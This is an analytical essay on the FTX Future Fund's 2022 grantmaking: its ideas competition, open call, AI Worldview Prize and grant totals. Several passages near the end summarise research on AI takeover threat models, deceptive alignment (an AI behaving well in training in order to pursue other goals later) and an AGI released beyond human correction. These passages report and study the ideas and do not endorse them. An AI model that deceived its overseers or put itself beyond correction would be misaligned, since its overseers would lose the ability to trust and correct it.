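- Elizabeth Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation group METR, proposed a company to supply alignment researchers with high-quality human data. Such data might consist of people's judgements on whether a critique of an argument is any good. Some research teams were managing their own contractors because existing suppliers did not fully meet their needs.
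- Marc-Everin Carauleanu proposed an organisation that would provide training data for any promising alignment project.
- Mark Xu wanted detailed, realistic stories of how the present might turn into a future with advanced technology, to help people feel what they had only understood in the abstract.

The other winning ideas were support for independent researchers, a translation service for effective altruist writing, and rules that would let regulators approve treatments more flexibly in a biological catastrophe. Barnes's and Carauleanu's ideas were so similar that Beckstead expected to add only one of them, or a blend, to the website.

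The fund also gave $5,000 to Fin Moorhouse for a separate list of projects, and $1,000 each to 15 honourable mentions. If every winner received the standard prize, the competition paid out $50,000, or about $50 per entry. Staff time probably mattered more than the prize money. Reading 1,000 entries once, at five minutes each, would take one person about two working weeks, and the open call was running at the same time.

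The team mostly got ideas it already knew from the project ideas competition. Beckstead wrote that none seemed exceptional enough to earn more than $5,000, and that the good entries mainly reminded the staff of a project they had forgotten or explained a project clearly. In March he was happy with the experiment overall, but by June the team had concluded that the competition and the public forms for recommending grants and prizes had provided less useful information than it had hoped.

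The format may have contributed to this. A week is enough time to write down an existing idea, and the fund asked people to model their entries on its own list. Beckstead found a specific approach to a problem far more useful than a general call for research, but a paragraph leaves little room to describe one.

A good idea also needs someone to carry it out. Jan Kulveit, commenting on the awards, made this point about the translation service. He argued that effective altruism spreads to a new country through a highly competent group who can work out what it means there, and that translating books without such a group often fails or does harm.

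A public vote would have chosen different winners. By one commenter's count, none of the three winning ideas posted publicly was among the 75 comments with the most votes, although eight of the nine public honourable mentions were. But the votes were a poor guide to quality, because most readers probably never reached the bottom of such a long page. At one point, the comment with the most votes was also the oldest. It proposed paying for retrospective evaluations of grants, including the fund's own, and received an honourable mention.

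### How people applied

The open call ran for three weeks, until March 21. On a Google form, applicants described their project in 100 words, named the most impressive thing they had done in their career, and estimated how much money the project could eventually use in a year. Founders of new organisations, especially ones less than a year old, also had to link to a one-minute video. The fund referred them to the video guidelines that Y Combinator, the start-up investor, gives its own applicants.

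The fund set no maximum for requests, but it set a minimum of $100,000 on its application page, to stay focused and divide the work with other funders. Six of the 69 grants were nevertheless for under $50,000, so the fund must have waived the minimum or given some applicants less than they asked for.

The application form was simple but caused some trouble. At least two applicants got an error for exceeding the length limit, though their answers were well under it. One of them put everything in an attached document instead and left most of the form blank. At one institution, security settings blocked the form because it allowed file uploads, and the fund suggested using a different Google account.

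### From 1,700 applications to 69 grants

Initial reviewers scored the applications out of ten. They gave 43% a 4 or higher, meaning funding was at least plausible, and the fund paid for 9% of those. They gave 20% a 6 or higher, meaning the application deserved fairly close consideration, and the fund paid for 18% of those. Subtracting the second group from the first gives approximate results for each range of scores.

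| First reviewer's score | Applications | Grants | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or higher | 340 | 61 | 18% |
| At least 4 but below 6 | 391 | 5 | 1% |
| Below 4 | 969 | 3 | 0.3% |
| All | 1,700 | 69 | 4% |

About 61 of the 69 grants therefore went to the top-rated fifth of applications. The fund published rounded percentages, so this number could be off by about three, and the number of grants in the bottom row could be anywhere from zero to seven.

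The pattern doesn't prove that the first reviewers had good judgement. A low score probably meant that nobody looked at the application as carefully again, which would make the score partly self-fulfilling. To test their judgement, the fund would have needed to give some low-scoring applications a full second review by people who didn't know the score.

A large majority of applications had little to do with the fund's goals, and staff could reject them quickly. They could also quickly approve some of the most obvious successes. They spent much of their time debating borderline cases.

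If most of these applications had scored 4 or 5, the debates led to about five grants, worth roughly $2 million at the average grant size, out of 391 applications. If most had scored higher, more of the grants were decided in the debates. The fund turned down more than four-fifths of the applications that its first reviewers had scored 6 or higher.

Even then, long debates may not have been worth the time. When a project is on the borderline, funding it and spending the money elsewhere are about equally good, as far as anyone can tell. Suppose a $400,000 project is equally likely to be 20% better or 20% worse than the next best use of the money. An investigation that always gave the right answer would be worth $40,000, because half the time it would change the fund's decision to an option worth $80,000 more. If the project is equally likely to be worthless or twice as good as the alternative,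 the same investigation would be worth $200,000.

Careful thought is worthwhile when the uncertainty is large and the staff can reduce it, or when a project could do harm, as some biosecurity projects could. But discussing a vague application again reduces the uncertainty very little, and vagueness was one of the team's most common complaints. The staff much preferred to see a first draft or prototype of what the applicant wanted to make. They would probably have learned more by asking borderline applicants for one than by debating again.

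The Future Fund team concluded that if it ran another open call, it would consider spending less time on borderline applications and relying more on contractors or regrantors to review them. It would also ask applicants to describe their plans more concretely and name the other funders they had applied to.

In the same update, the fund gave two totals for the 69 grants, about $26 million in the summary and $27 million in the detailed section. It did not explain the difference. The higher figure matches the fund's breakdown by area and brings the sum for all its programs closer to the $132 million it reported. Either way, the average grant was between $375,000 and $395,000.

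### Silence and missing paperwork

The team had said it aimed to decide on most proposals within 14 days. It decided on a large majority within roughly two weeks and sent an update to nearly everyone else. About 12% of applications, or some 200, took longer because they were complex, asked for a lot of money, arrived near the deadline or came from fields the staff knew less well.

Some applicants still heard nothing. Many of them commented on the launch post (FTX Future Fund, 2022), since the fund had no contact form and asked people to post their questions there. Several had not seen a confirmation and wondered whether they had actually submitted their applications. Another applicant found the automatic message in a spam folder and posted its subject line so that others could search for it. Someone who had submitted two proposals received one rejection, which did not identify the proposal.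 After the 14 days had passed, people asked the team to send a mass email about its progress.

In June, one applicant was still waiting for a decision and could not reply to the confirmation email, which came from a no-reply address. Someone then offered, by private message, to find out what had happened. Another applicant had been told to expect an answer by April 20 and had written to ask about it, but was still waiting after that date.

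If the fund had lost track of 1% of applications, 17 people would have received no answer, enough to fill a comment thread with complaints. The complaints are therefore compatible with a process that worked for nearly everyone. But the fund had promised to keep applicants posted, and one email to all of them could have prevented many of the complaints.

The missing legal details may have done more harm, because they could stop people from applying. A commenter explained that universities often charge 25% to 40% or more in overhead, but accept a lower rate, such as the fund's 10%, if the funder has publicly declared one. On a project with direct costs of $100,000, the lower rate could reduce the total from $140,000 to $110,000.

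The University of California, Irvine, was happy to accept the 10% rate, but state tax law and university policy required proof that the FTX Foundation was a registered charity. Staff could not find any, so the university could apply only at its full rate, which the fund had ruled out.

A manager at the University of California, Santa Cruz, commented on the FTX Future Fund's launch announcement to ask for proof that the foundation legally existed, its full name, its physical address and documents showing its charitable status. Other readers downvoted the comment. One reader noticed that the manager had posted the request twice, months apart, and assumed that nobody had answered.

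Beckstead did tell another applicant that the money could come from several sources, including a nonprofit called FTX Foundation Inc. and a board member's donor-advised fund (an account at a charity from which a donor recommends grants). This flexibility probably made it easier to pay individuals and companies, but a university's grants office needs to know who the sponsor is. Nobody reported how many academics gave up for this reason.

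### What the team had hoped for

In June the team compared the results of the open call with six hopes.

| Hope | Result |
|---|---|
| Sympathetic founders from neighbouring networks start new projects | Worse than expected |
| Effective altruists send in ambitious proposals the fund would not otherwise have considered | Somewhat better |
| People launch massively scalable projects | Worse |
| People launch projects from the published list | About as expected |
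| The fund learns of projects it might otherwise have missed | As expected in biosecurity, worse elsewhere |
| All this takes little staff time | Worse: about twice as long as hoped |

The range of applications was the one result that beat expectations, which were low. The team had thought it might receive much the same applications as other effective altruist funders. It got many familiar ones, but also some that were new, interesting and large. Ray Amjad, for example, received $300,000 to create an organisation that would search the world for talented students.

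The fund probably encouraged the requests for massive sums by setting no limit and asking about a project's maximum scale. The grants were much smaller. The 14 grants of at least $500,000 averaged about $1.1 million.

Biosecurity was the clearest success. It accounted for 16 grants and $12 million, more than two-fifths of the money, while regrantors had put only about $1 million into the field. The open call led the fund to several people working on better protective equipment and ways to destroy pathogens. Justin Mares, for example, received $140,000 to study whether electromagnetic radiation could inactivate viruses. SecureBio, which works on screening synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences, received $1.2 million to hire staff.

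In AI, the open call led to 15 grants worth $5 million. The team singled out only one of them as a discovery, a grant for the mathematician Lionel Levine to work on alignment.

The fund did not explain the difference between the two fields, but a likely reason is that many more outsiders had expertise that was useful for biosecurity. An engineer who designs respirators can propose a better one without knowing anything about longtermism. In early 2022, few people outside a small community were working on alignment, and a newcomer would have had to learn the subject before writing a good proposal.

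The team estimated that its other activities, including regranting, produced more than twice as much value per hour as the open call. It still considered the open call a reasonable return on its time and money, and was excited about some of the new projects.

### Were three weeks enough?

The team had pictured technology founders who had read *The Precipice* and would start something if a funder explained what it wanted and made applying easy. The team "didn't really get much of that". This suggests that few such founders exist, or that an open call does not reach them.

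In the most popular comment on the June update, a reader disputed this, doubting that three weeks was long enough for people outside effective altruism, especially those with full-time jobs, to develop an idea worth funding. If three weeks was too short, the fund should have changed its mind very little about such founders. A second commenter had connections to both effective altruism and cryptocurrency and followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter, but only heard of the fund in mid-April, after the call had closed.

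To illustrate the objection with invented numbers, suppose the team initially thought willing founders were equally likely to be plentiful or rare. If they were rare, the chance that few would come forward would be 95%, whatever the deadline. If they were plentiful, a three-week call might still have an 80% chance of attracting few, because most would not be ready in time. A disappointing result would then raise the probability that founders are rare only from 50% to 54%. With a six-month call, the 80% might fall to 30%, and the same result would raise the probability to 76%, so the short deadline would have made the test much less decisive than the team wanted.

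The number of applications partly counts against the objection. The call clearly reached people well beyond effective altruism, since most of the applications had little to do with the fund's goals. But the team complained that many applicants had "shoehorned" their projects into its areas of interest, which is what a short deadline would produce. Someone with a job and three weeks to apply will probably submit a project they already have and adjust the description to fit.

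Other features of the call also worked against newcomers. The $100,000 minimum ruled out anyone who wanted a few months' pay to explore an idea before committing to it. One reader of the launch post warned that a small team judging many short proposals quickly would rely on applicants' reputations, which favours people at famous institutions and established effective altruist organisations. The team measured the call's success by where the applications that interested it came from, so if reviewers preferred familiar people and language, outsiders would seem rarer than they were.

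The regranting program offers some evidence that willing founders did exist. The team reported that regrantors had found impressive founders it had not known about, and one regrantor's first grant had led someone from the start-up world to create an effective altruist nonprofit. A personal approach may recruit founders better than an advertisement. That would support the team's preference for regranting, but it would also make the poor response to the open call weak evidence of how many willing founders there were.

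A longer second round would have been a fairer test. Another reader had suggested accepting ideas all year and assessing them in batches, which would have removed the deadline without requiring staff to assess ideas continuously. In June the team said it would reconsider an open call when it had more capacity and a more efficient process, but it never held another.

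## What were the AI Worldview Prize and the fund's other prizes meant to test?

On September 23, 2022, the Future Fund announced the AI Worldview Prize, offering up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its view of the future of AI. It planned to keep the prize open for three months, but FTX collapsed after seven weeks and the fund never chose a winner.

One of the fund's two aims was to find mistakes in its own thinking. Beckstead, who wrote the announcement, thought the fund's interest in AI depended on difficult judgements that outsiders had not examined closely enough. He considered it quite possible that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow", that the fund should focus on AI even more, or that it was working on the wrong parts of the problem. He strongly suspected that at least one of these was true, and finding out which could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars.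 For a fund giving away $100 million, a $1.5 million prize would be worth its cost if it improved the rest of the giving by more than about 1.5%.

The other aim was to test prizes as a way to give money. A prize pays for finished work, so the fund would not have to guess who would do well, as it did with regranting and the open call, but entrants would risk working for nothing. The fund's competition for project ideas had paid $5,000 for a paragraph. This time it offered sums large enough to tempt busy experts, partly to test the occasional claim that specialists could easily refute speculation about AI but did not bother to.

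### The three propositions

The largest prizes depended on three probabilities. An entry won if it moved one of them to a threshold.

| Proposition | Probability in 2022 | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity will go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential because it loses control of AGI | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI will arrive by January 1, 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
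| AGI will arrive by January 1, 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |

The probabilities were Beckstead's own, and according to a footnote, his colleagues and the donors might not share them. He meant them as fair betting odds, at which he would be equally willing to bet for or against. A commenter pointed out that nobody can collect on a bet about human extinction. Beckstead replied that he had in mind something like an observer outside the world.

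Beckstead defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) by its economic effects. He asked readers to imagine that computer programs could do any job a human can for $25 an hour or less, so that AI managers and workers could run entire companies. AGI would count as developed once AI systems had transformed the world as profoundly as that would, even if they had not replaced every worker. An AI that wiped out humanity would also count, even though extinction might not show up as economic growth. Beckstead told a commenter that a person using AI to create a deadly virus would not count, but that he would probably count an AI that formed the plan itself and released the virus without human direction.

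Beckstead relied on a report by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy to estimate the risk from AGI. The report breaks the risk into a chain of premises and gives each a probability. To estimate when AGI would arrive, Beckstead blended several rough models into a single curve that starts with about twice as much probability per year as it has at the end of the century. The published figures of 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100 fit a curve that starts at about 1% a year and falls steadily to 0.5% a year in 2100. That curve also gives about 41% by 2070. Multiplying this by the 15% in the first proposition implies roughly a 6% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and leads to such a catastrophe.

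### The awards and the second jury

The fund offered these awards:

- $1.5 million for moving the first probability, or the probability of AGI by 2043, below 3% or above 75%
- $500,000 for moving any of the three probabilities to a threshold in the table
- $200,000 for a new standard reference on one of the questions, or for the standard critique of the fund's position, even if no probability crossed a threshold
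- $50,000 each for the three analyses that most informed the fund's thinking
- $15,000 each for the next three to ten

Even if nobody changed Beckstead's mind, the fund would therefore pay at least six people a total of $195,000.

Entrants could reasonably doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI safety would admit the spending was a mistake. The fund therefore planned a second jury of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. They would review a selection of popular or nominated entries for any that deserved a prize but had not received one. If they found that an entry should have won $500,000 or more, the fund would award it at least $200,000, with a limit of one such award per proposition.

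Beckstead conceded that superforecasters had proved themselves only on shorter-term questions, and described them as a lay jury of smart, impartial people. Good Judgment Inc, which would choose them, had itself received money from the fund through the open call, so it was a slightly awkward choice to guarantee independence.

### What a consistent judge can expect

A judge with consistent beliefs can't expect to be moved in a known direction. If Beckstead had expected the entries to lower his 15%, he would already have had a reason to lower it. The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* derives this from the rules of probability. For a hypothesis H and a possible piece of evidence E,

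P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

The left side is the judge's belief today. The right side is the average of the beliefs the judge might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. A likely small shift in one direction must therefore balance an unlikely large shift in the other.

Suppose Beckstead was certain to keep reading until his 15% reached exactly 7% or 35%, and let q be the chance that he reached 35% first. The average of the two outcomes must equal 15, so

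35q + 7(1 − q) = 15

This gives q = 8/28 = 2/7, or about 29%, so he should have thought himself two and a half times as likely to reach the reassuring threshold first as the other one. The thresholds for AGI by 2043 give the same answer, since 45q + 10(1 − q) = 20 also gives q = 2/7.

A similar argument limits the chance that an entrant wins $1.5 million by raising his estimate of the risk. Let r be the chance that he ever reaches 75%. His belief can't fall below zero in the other cases, so its average is at least 75r. That average must also equal 15, so r is at most 15/75, or 20%. Even 20% is generous, because it assumes that any evidence that didn't take him to 75% would eventually convince him there was no risk. Within three months, he might well not reach any threshold.

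These limits apply to Beckstead's own expectations. Several commenters thought the risk was well above 35%, so it was consistent for them to expect good arguments to raise his estimate. It was also consistent for Beckstead to suspect that the fund was wrong about AI, because he named possible mistakes in both directions.

### Objections from readers

Beckstead immediately invited criticism in the comments under the Future Fund's announcement, asking readers to suppose that no entry had changed the fund's mind and to say what the fund should have done differently.

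Some people disliked having the person to be persuaded also act as the judge. Guy Raveh thought it weird to spend so much on changing one person's views when the fund could reward arguments that persuade many people. The fund had said in its announcement that it claimed no special authority and was using its own probabilities because it would learn the most that way. This makes sense for improving a funder's decisions, since an argument that convinces everyone except the funder doesn't change how it spends its money, but it is a weaker way to find out whether the funder is right. The philosopher David Thorstad asked for judges who worried less about AI, because people find it hard to evaluate views that differ radically from their own.

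Others wanted to know what Beckstead's views depended on. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had started writing an entry but could not tell whether it addressed the fund's main uncertainties. Beckstead referred him to Carlsmith's premises and suggested explaining why their probabilities should differ. The commenter nostalgebraist pointed out that Open Philanthropy had already paid experts to review several of the reports Beckstead cited. One economist had put the chance of AI causing explosive growth at about zero, and nostalgebraist asked why such reviews had not changed anyone's mind. Tom Davidson, who wrote two of the reports, said he had published a response to each reviewer and that the reviews were more favourable than the quotations suggested.

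Yonatan Cale worried that entrants might attack arguments the fund did not believe, and that if nobody won, the fund might treat the unclaimed $1.5 million as strong evidence that it was right. The fund had said only that a failure could count against prizes as a way of finding such knowledge, depending on how it happened.

A second group of objections concerned the rewards for large shifts. One reader asked whether a shaky argument for a big change could beat a solid argument for a small one. Beckstead replied that soundness and plausibility would affect how far his probabilities moved. Pablo, another commenter, argued that an analysis confirming the fund's numbers could also be valuable, because a funder that is surer of its views might sensibly spend faster. Beckstead called this reasonable but wanted to keep the contest simple. He also thought seeing the best opposing arguments would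 do the most to make his views more robust.

Nuño Sempere proposed paying for each bit of information, where one bit is a doubling or halving of the odds. The fund's rules left it unclear who would be paid if two entries each moved Beckstead halfway to a threshold. They also gave someone who knew of evidence on both sides a reason to present only one side. The fine print let the fund split credit between entries that crossed a threshold together, which partly addressed the first problem but not the second.

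For upward shifts that reached a threshold, the fund's rewards were already fairly close to those in Sempere's scheme. Moving from 15% to 35% takes about 1.6 bits and moving from 15% to 75% takes about 4.1, so the fund was offering about $310,000 per bit for the first shift and $370,000 for the second. Sempere's scheme would mainly have helped people whose arguments were good but fell short of a threshold.

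Owen Cotton-Barratt defended the focus on large shifts. Suppose a funder thinks two scenarios equally likely and splits its money evenly between them. If its estimate moves by one percentage point, it should move 1% of its money, and each dollar it moves does about 1% more good. A ten-point shift makes both figures about ten times as large, so it is worth about a hundred times as much. Sempere accepted that big shifts might be much more valuable, but thought paying people for information would still distort their writing less than paying them to change minds.

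The narrow questions were harder to defend. The fund had said it might be working on the wrong aspects of AI, but Michael Dickens noted that someone who proved this could not win a large prize for it. He added that cutting the risk estimate from 15% to 1.5% would affect the value of AI safety work about as much as finding that the problem was ten times as expensive to solve, and that the second might be much easier to argue for. Beckstead replied that this was an experiment, and that the fund had wanted to start with something it could explain and judge cleanly.

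Even the chosen questions were vague in places. A commenter called TruePath imagined a nuclear war that would have happened anyway, but in which AGI supplied some of the intelligence reports. It was unclear whether the resulting extinction would count as caused by AGI, and TruePath promised to exploit the ambiguity unless the fund removed it. In reply to another reader, Beckstead said that a pleasant future with 1% or less of humanity's potential value would count as a catastrophe. He said that a terrible future caused by an AI that faithfully followed someone's mistaken values would not, though he called that "a really big deal".

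The rule against dangerous information created another difficulty. Grant Fleming thought one of the better arguments for AGI arriving late was that current systems lack an essential component that researchers are neglecting. To make this argument convincing, an entrant would have to name the component, and the fund might then disqualify the entry for helping people build AGI.

Readers also asked the fund to allow more time and to read more of the entries. Linch expected a three-month window to suit people who already had an argument or a draft, and suggested six months or a year. The fund did not plan to read every entry, and would rely partly on people it trusted to point out good ones. One commenter wanted at least an intern to skim each entry, noting that half the winners of a recent Open Philanthropy contest had attracted almost no attention beforehand.

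### Three of the entries

The entries ranged from careful papers to posts that readers voted below zero. Three of the best-received came from people with research backgrounds. The AI Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* lists them all.

The first, by Katja Grace, listed what AI Impacts (2022) described as sixteen weaknesses in the usual case for worrying about AI. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets out that case, starting with the claim that superhuman AI systems will probably be "goal-directed", meaning that they will steer the world towards particular outcomes. The next claims are that their goals will probably be bad for humans and that they will be able to overpower us.

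Grace found gaps in every step. People use "goal-directed" in several senses, and the kind of goal-directedness that makes an AI useful may be much weaker than the kind that would make it dangerous. The difference between an AI's values and human values might also be too small to matter much. Image generators learn to draw convincing human faces without anyone specifying what a face is, so AI systems might similarly learn what people care about. One weakness of this example is that an AI can understand human values very well without acting on them. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) replied in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that existing work already answers some of her points and that others disappear if the original argument is put slightly differently.

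Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, gave a reason to raise the 15%. He doubted the common hope that a safe AGI, built first by careful developers, could protect everyone from dangerous ones built later. If he is right, solving alignment for one system is not enough. Attacking is often easier than defending. A rogue AGI could release a pandemic, while a safe one would have to protect billions of people. Humans might also not trust the safe AGI with enough money and freedom to protect them. He thought protection might require extreme measures, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI or releasing a friendly AGI that humans could no longer correct.

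The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argued in the opposite direction. They separated AI systems that carry out short tasks from systems that pursue long-term goals of their own. In their view, an AI could seize control only if it were much better at long-term strategy than humans who have powerful short-term AI tools. They doubted that it would be, because the world is so chaotic that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns as plans get longer. Their argument depends on humans continuing to make the long-term decisions, so it is less reassuring if companies and governments hand those decisions to AI because that is cheaper or faster.

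### Open Philanthropy's replacement

After the team resigned, Beckstead added a personal note to the announcement saying that the prizes were now very unlikely to be paid and that he was sad about the disruption. Besides the usual risk of losing, entrants had unknowingly taken on the risk that the sponsor would disappear.

On November 21, ten days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy (2022) promised to run its own contest, with a smaller prize pool, so that people would not have wasted their work. In March 2023, Open Philanthropy (2023) opened the contest to anything first published since the day of the Future Fund's announcement. It offered $225,000 across six prizes and kept two of the three questions, dropping the one about AGI by 2100.

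The new rules met some of the objections to the old ones. An essay could succeed without moving a judge's central estimate, by changing the shape of the judge's probability distribution or identifying a disagreement worth investigating. Changing judges' beliefs counted for 67% of the score and clarifying concepts for 33%. But the judges were all anonymous Open Philanthropy staff. Thorstad again asked for outside judges, pointing out that a foundation would ordinarily put only one or two of its own people on such a panel. Jason Schukraft, who ran the contest, shared the worry about groupthink but thought an outside judge could not easily represent the views the contest was meant to change.

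The contest received 135 submissions, according to Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. The winners were:

- Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow ($50,000), who argued that financial markets do not expect AGI within 30 years. If investors expected to be much richer soon, or dead, they would save less and real interest rates would rise.
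- Quintin Pope ($50,000), who argued that human evolution gives no reason to expect AI systems to make a sudden leap in ability that leaves their alignment behind.
- David Wheaton ($37,500), who put the chance of "deceptive alignment" arising by default below 1%. This is when an AI behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later.
- Zach Freitas-Groff ($37,500), who estimated the risk of an AI takeover from the frequency of comparable events.
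- Michael Cohen ($25,000), who argued that AI systems trained to imitate humans are probably safe.
- Alex Bates ($25,000), who replaced single estimates for Carlsmith's premises with ranges, and concluded that most plausible futures are fairly safe while a few are very dangerous.

At least two of these began with the Future Fund's prize. Bates had posted his essay as an entry in October 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* (2022). Freitas-Groff had commented on the announcement the day it appeared, looking for someone to help collect comparable cases. The prize therefore prompted useful work without paying for it. The replacement's top award was a thirtieth of the original, which suggests that a contest like this may not need $1.5 million to attract good entries, although some authors had started when the larger sum was on offer.

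All the winning essays leaned towards less concern about AI than the judges had, as one might expect in a contest that invited challenges to their views, but the essays did not change those views much. Schukraft cautioned that the judges did not endorse every argument and that another panel might have picked different winners.

Open Philanthropy thought the best recent challenge came from outside the contest. It gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts forecast existential risks and tried to persuade one another. The typical superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the typical AI expert at 3%. Months of argument barely narrowed the gap, which suggests that an essay would be unlikely to settle these questions.

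### How the numbers compare with later forecasts

Open Philanthropy's judges in 2023 disagreed with each other by as much as the Future Fund had hoped to move Beckstead. Their estimates for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, which were the two thresholds for a $500,000 prize. For catastrophe given AGI by 2070, their estimates ranged from about 5% to about 50%, which is wider than the thresholds. Someone could have won $500,000 by persuading Beckstead to agree with one of those judges. The judges had read much the same reports and reached very different conclusions, so the main obstacle was probably not a shortage of arguments.

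AI researchers' forecasts moved earlier soon after the prize closed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers that Grace led in late 2023, reported an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060. But in the 2023 survey, the date for machines that could fully automate every occupation was 2116. The gap between the answers to these similar-sounding questions shows how much a forecast of AGI can depend on its wording. Beckstead's definition mixes the two, since it starts from jobs but requires only an equally profound transformation.

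By December 2026, AI had not transformed the economy on the scale that Beckstead's definition of AGI requires. On his original curve, four years without AGI would lower the chance of its arriving by 2043 from 20% to about 16%. A forecaster who now gives a higher figure either started with a higher estimate than Beckstead's or raised their estimate because of progress since then.

### The blog prize and the criticism contest

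The fund also put $900,000 into a blog prize run by the Effective Ideas project, which offered up to five $100,000 awards for new or recent blogs on effective altruism and related subjects. It tested whether prizes could bring new writers into public conversation. The judges were rewarding a body of work, so they did not need to decide whether any one argument was correct.

A further $100,000 went to a contest for criticism of effective altruism. The contest ran over the summer of 2022 and attracted 341 entries. Unlike the Worldview Prize, it let entrants choose what to criticize, including the movement's methods and institutions. Bates won one of the top prizes for a critique of how GiveWell calculates the cost-effectiveness of charities. Jennifer Lin won another for a review of Ajeya Cotra's report on when AGI might arrive, one of the reports Beckstead cited in explaining his 20%.

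## How much did the fund commit, and to which causes?

The Future Fund had committed about $132 million by mid-June 2022 and about $160 million by September 1. These figures count money the fund had decided to give, whether or not it had paid. The fund still owed about $90 million when FTX collapsed, so recipients had probably received around half of what it had promised. AI had more grants than any other area, but biorisk and effective altruism each had considerably larger total commitments.

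### The June accounts

The Future Fund published a breakdown of its first 262 grants and investments, counting each award under one area.

| Area | Awards | Share of awards | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | 61 | 23% | $34M | 26% |
| Biorisk and recovery from catastrophe | 30 | 11% | $30M | 23% |
| Artificial intelligence | 76 | 29% | $20M | 15% |
| Other | 17 | 6% | $16M | 12% |
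| Empowering exceptional people | 18 | 7% | $10M | 8% |
| Epistemic institutions | 21 | 8% | $8M | 6% |
| Economic growth | 9 | 3% | $7M | 5% |
| Values and reflective processes | 13 | 5% | $3M | 2% |
| Great power relations | 6 | 2% | $2M | 2% |
| Research that can help us improve | 4 | 2% | $1M | 1% |
| Space governance | 7 | 3% | under $1M | under 1% |
| All areas | 262 | | $132M | |

The next table divides the same awards by channel. Staff-led grants are those the fund's staff found and decided on, outside the regranting program and the open call.

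| Channel | Awards | Share of awards | Money | Share of money | Average award | Money for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | 64% | $31M | 23% | $185,000 | $11M |
| Open call | 69 | 26% | $27M | 20% | $390,000 | $5M |
| Staff-led | 25 | 10% | $73M | 55% | $2.9M | $5M |

The fund rounded its figures, which is why AI comes to $21 million by channel and $20 million by area.

The fund had set out to test two methods, regranting and an open call. Together they accounted for nine in ten of the awards but less than half of the money. Most of the money was awarded in the conventional way, by a few experienced people who chose organisations they already knew about or had come across.

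The 41 awards of $500,000 or more accounted for $109 million, or about 83% of the money. The 119 awards of less than $50,000 totaled about $2 million, roughly the size of a single grant the fund made to Lightcone Infrastructure.

### Why AI had 29% of the awards and 15% of the money

AI grants were about as large as other grants made through the same channels. The average AI regrant was about $183,000, almost the same as the average for all regrants, and AI grants from the open call were only slightly smaller than the others. But the large awards came from the fund's staff, and only one of the staff's 25 awards was for AI.

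Regrantors put about 35% of their money into AI, compared with 19% for the open call and 7% for staff-led grants. Excluding staff-led grants, AI received about 28% of the money, close to its share of the awards.

Two awards of about $5 million each made up half of all the AI money, while the other 74 AI awards averaged about $135,000. One of the two was a regrant to Ought, which was building a research assistant based on a language model, and the other was the only staff-led AI award. Without the Ought grant, the regrantors' AI share falls from 35% to 23%. With so much of the money in two awards, the totals are too uneven to conclude that regrantors cared more about AI than the staff did.

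The fund did not explain why its staff made only one AI award. Open Philanthropy already supported many of the established AI safety organisations, so perhaps few large ones still needed a new funder. Biosecurity also offers more ways to spend a large sum at once, because a vaccine company needs laboratories and clinical trials, while an alignment researcher in 2022 mostly needed a salary and computing time.

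### The staff-led grants

The team did not regard its own grants as a test of anything. Five of the largest awards came to about $46 million, more than a third of everything the fund had committed:

- **Longview Philanthropy**, $15 million to make grants of its own in nuclear weapons policy, global priorities research (the academic study of which problems matter most) and other longtermist causes
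- **The Centre for Effective Altruism**, about $14 million for its general costs, including conferences, student groups and websites
- **HelixNano**, a $10 million investment in laboratory work and early human trials for a vaccine against all variants of Covid
- **The Atlas Fellowship**, $5 million for its scholarships and a summer program
- **Lightcone Infrastructure**, $2 million for LessWrong, events and an office for effective altruist organisations

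More than half of the fund's money went to these grants. Beckstead and colleagues had expected them to be pretty good and a decent use of staff time, but also that the best ones "would largely get funded anyway" and that the method would not scale massively. In June they reported that their experience had generally matched these expectations.

A grant can still do some good if another funder would have made it. If Open Philanthropy would otherwise have given the Centre for Effective Altruism the same $14 million, the Future Fund's grant freed that money for Open Philanthropy's next-best project. The grant's real effect is then whatever that project achieved. That could be a lot if good projects lacked funding, but less if funders already had more money than projects to fund.

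The team considered the Longview grant the most distinctive of the group because it was also a kind of regranting, through an organisation instead of individuals. Moving it to the regranting row would raise that channel to about $46 million, or 35% of the money, and lower the staff-led share to 44%. Open Philanthropy also allocated $150 million to programs at other grantmakers that year, according to Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*.

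Fortune (2022) noted the fund's large donations to groups that promote effective altruism and to groups with close ties to its own board. MacAskill, for example, had co-founded both the Centre for Effective Altruism and Giving What We Can, which received $700,000. Such overlaps were hard to avoid in a small movement, but they are a reason to want an outside opinion on the grants. Staff-led grants required the least outside input, whereas a regrant required at least a regrantor and the staff to agree.

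The $132 million also includes investments, which can return money to the investor, sometimes with a profit. *FTX grants*, a copy of the fund's public lists dated July 27, 2022, includes about $19 million in investments, most of it in companies working on vaccines and diagnostics. One of the smallest was $200,000 for Anysphere, which was then building a private messaging platform and later made the coding tool Cursor.

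### What the AI label leaves out

The $20 million probably understates how much the fund helped AI safety. The one staff-led AI award was for about $5 million, so the grants to Longview, the Centre for Effective Altruism and Lightcone must all have counted under other areas, and Longview's $15 million is evidently the single staff-led award under "other". But LessWrong has long been one of the main places where people discuss AI alignment, and Lightcone's office was open to people working on it. Student groups and the Atlas Fellowship also introduced people to the subject, and some of them went on to work in it.

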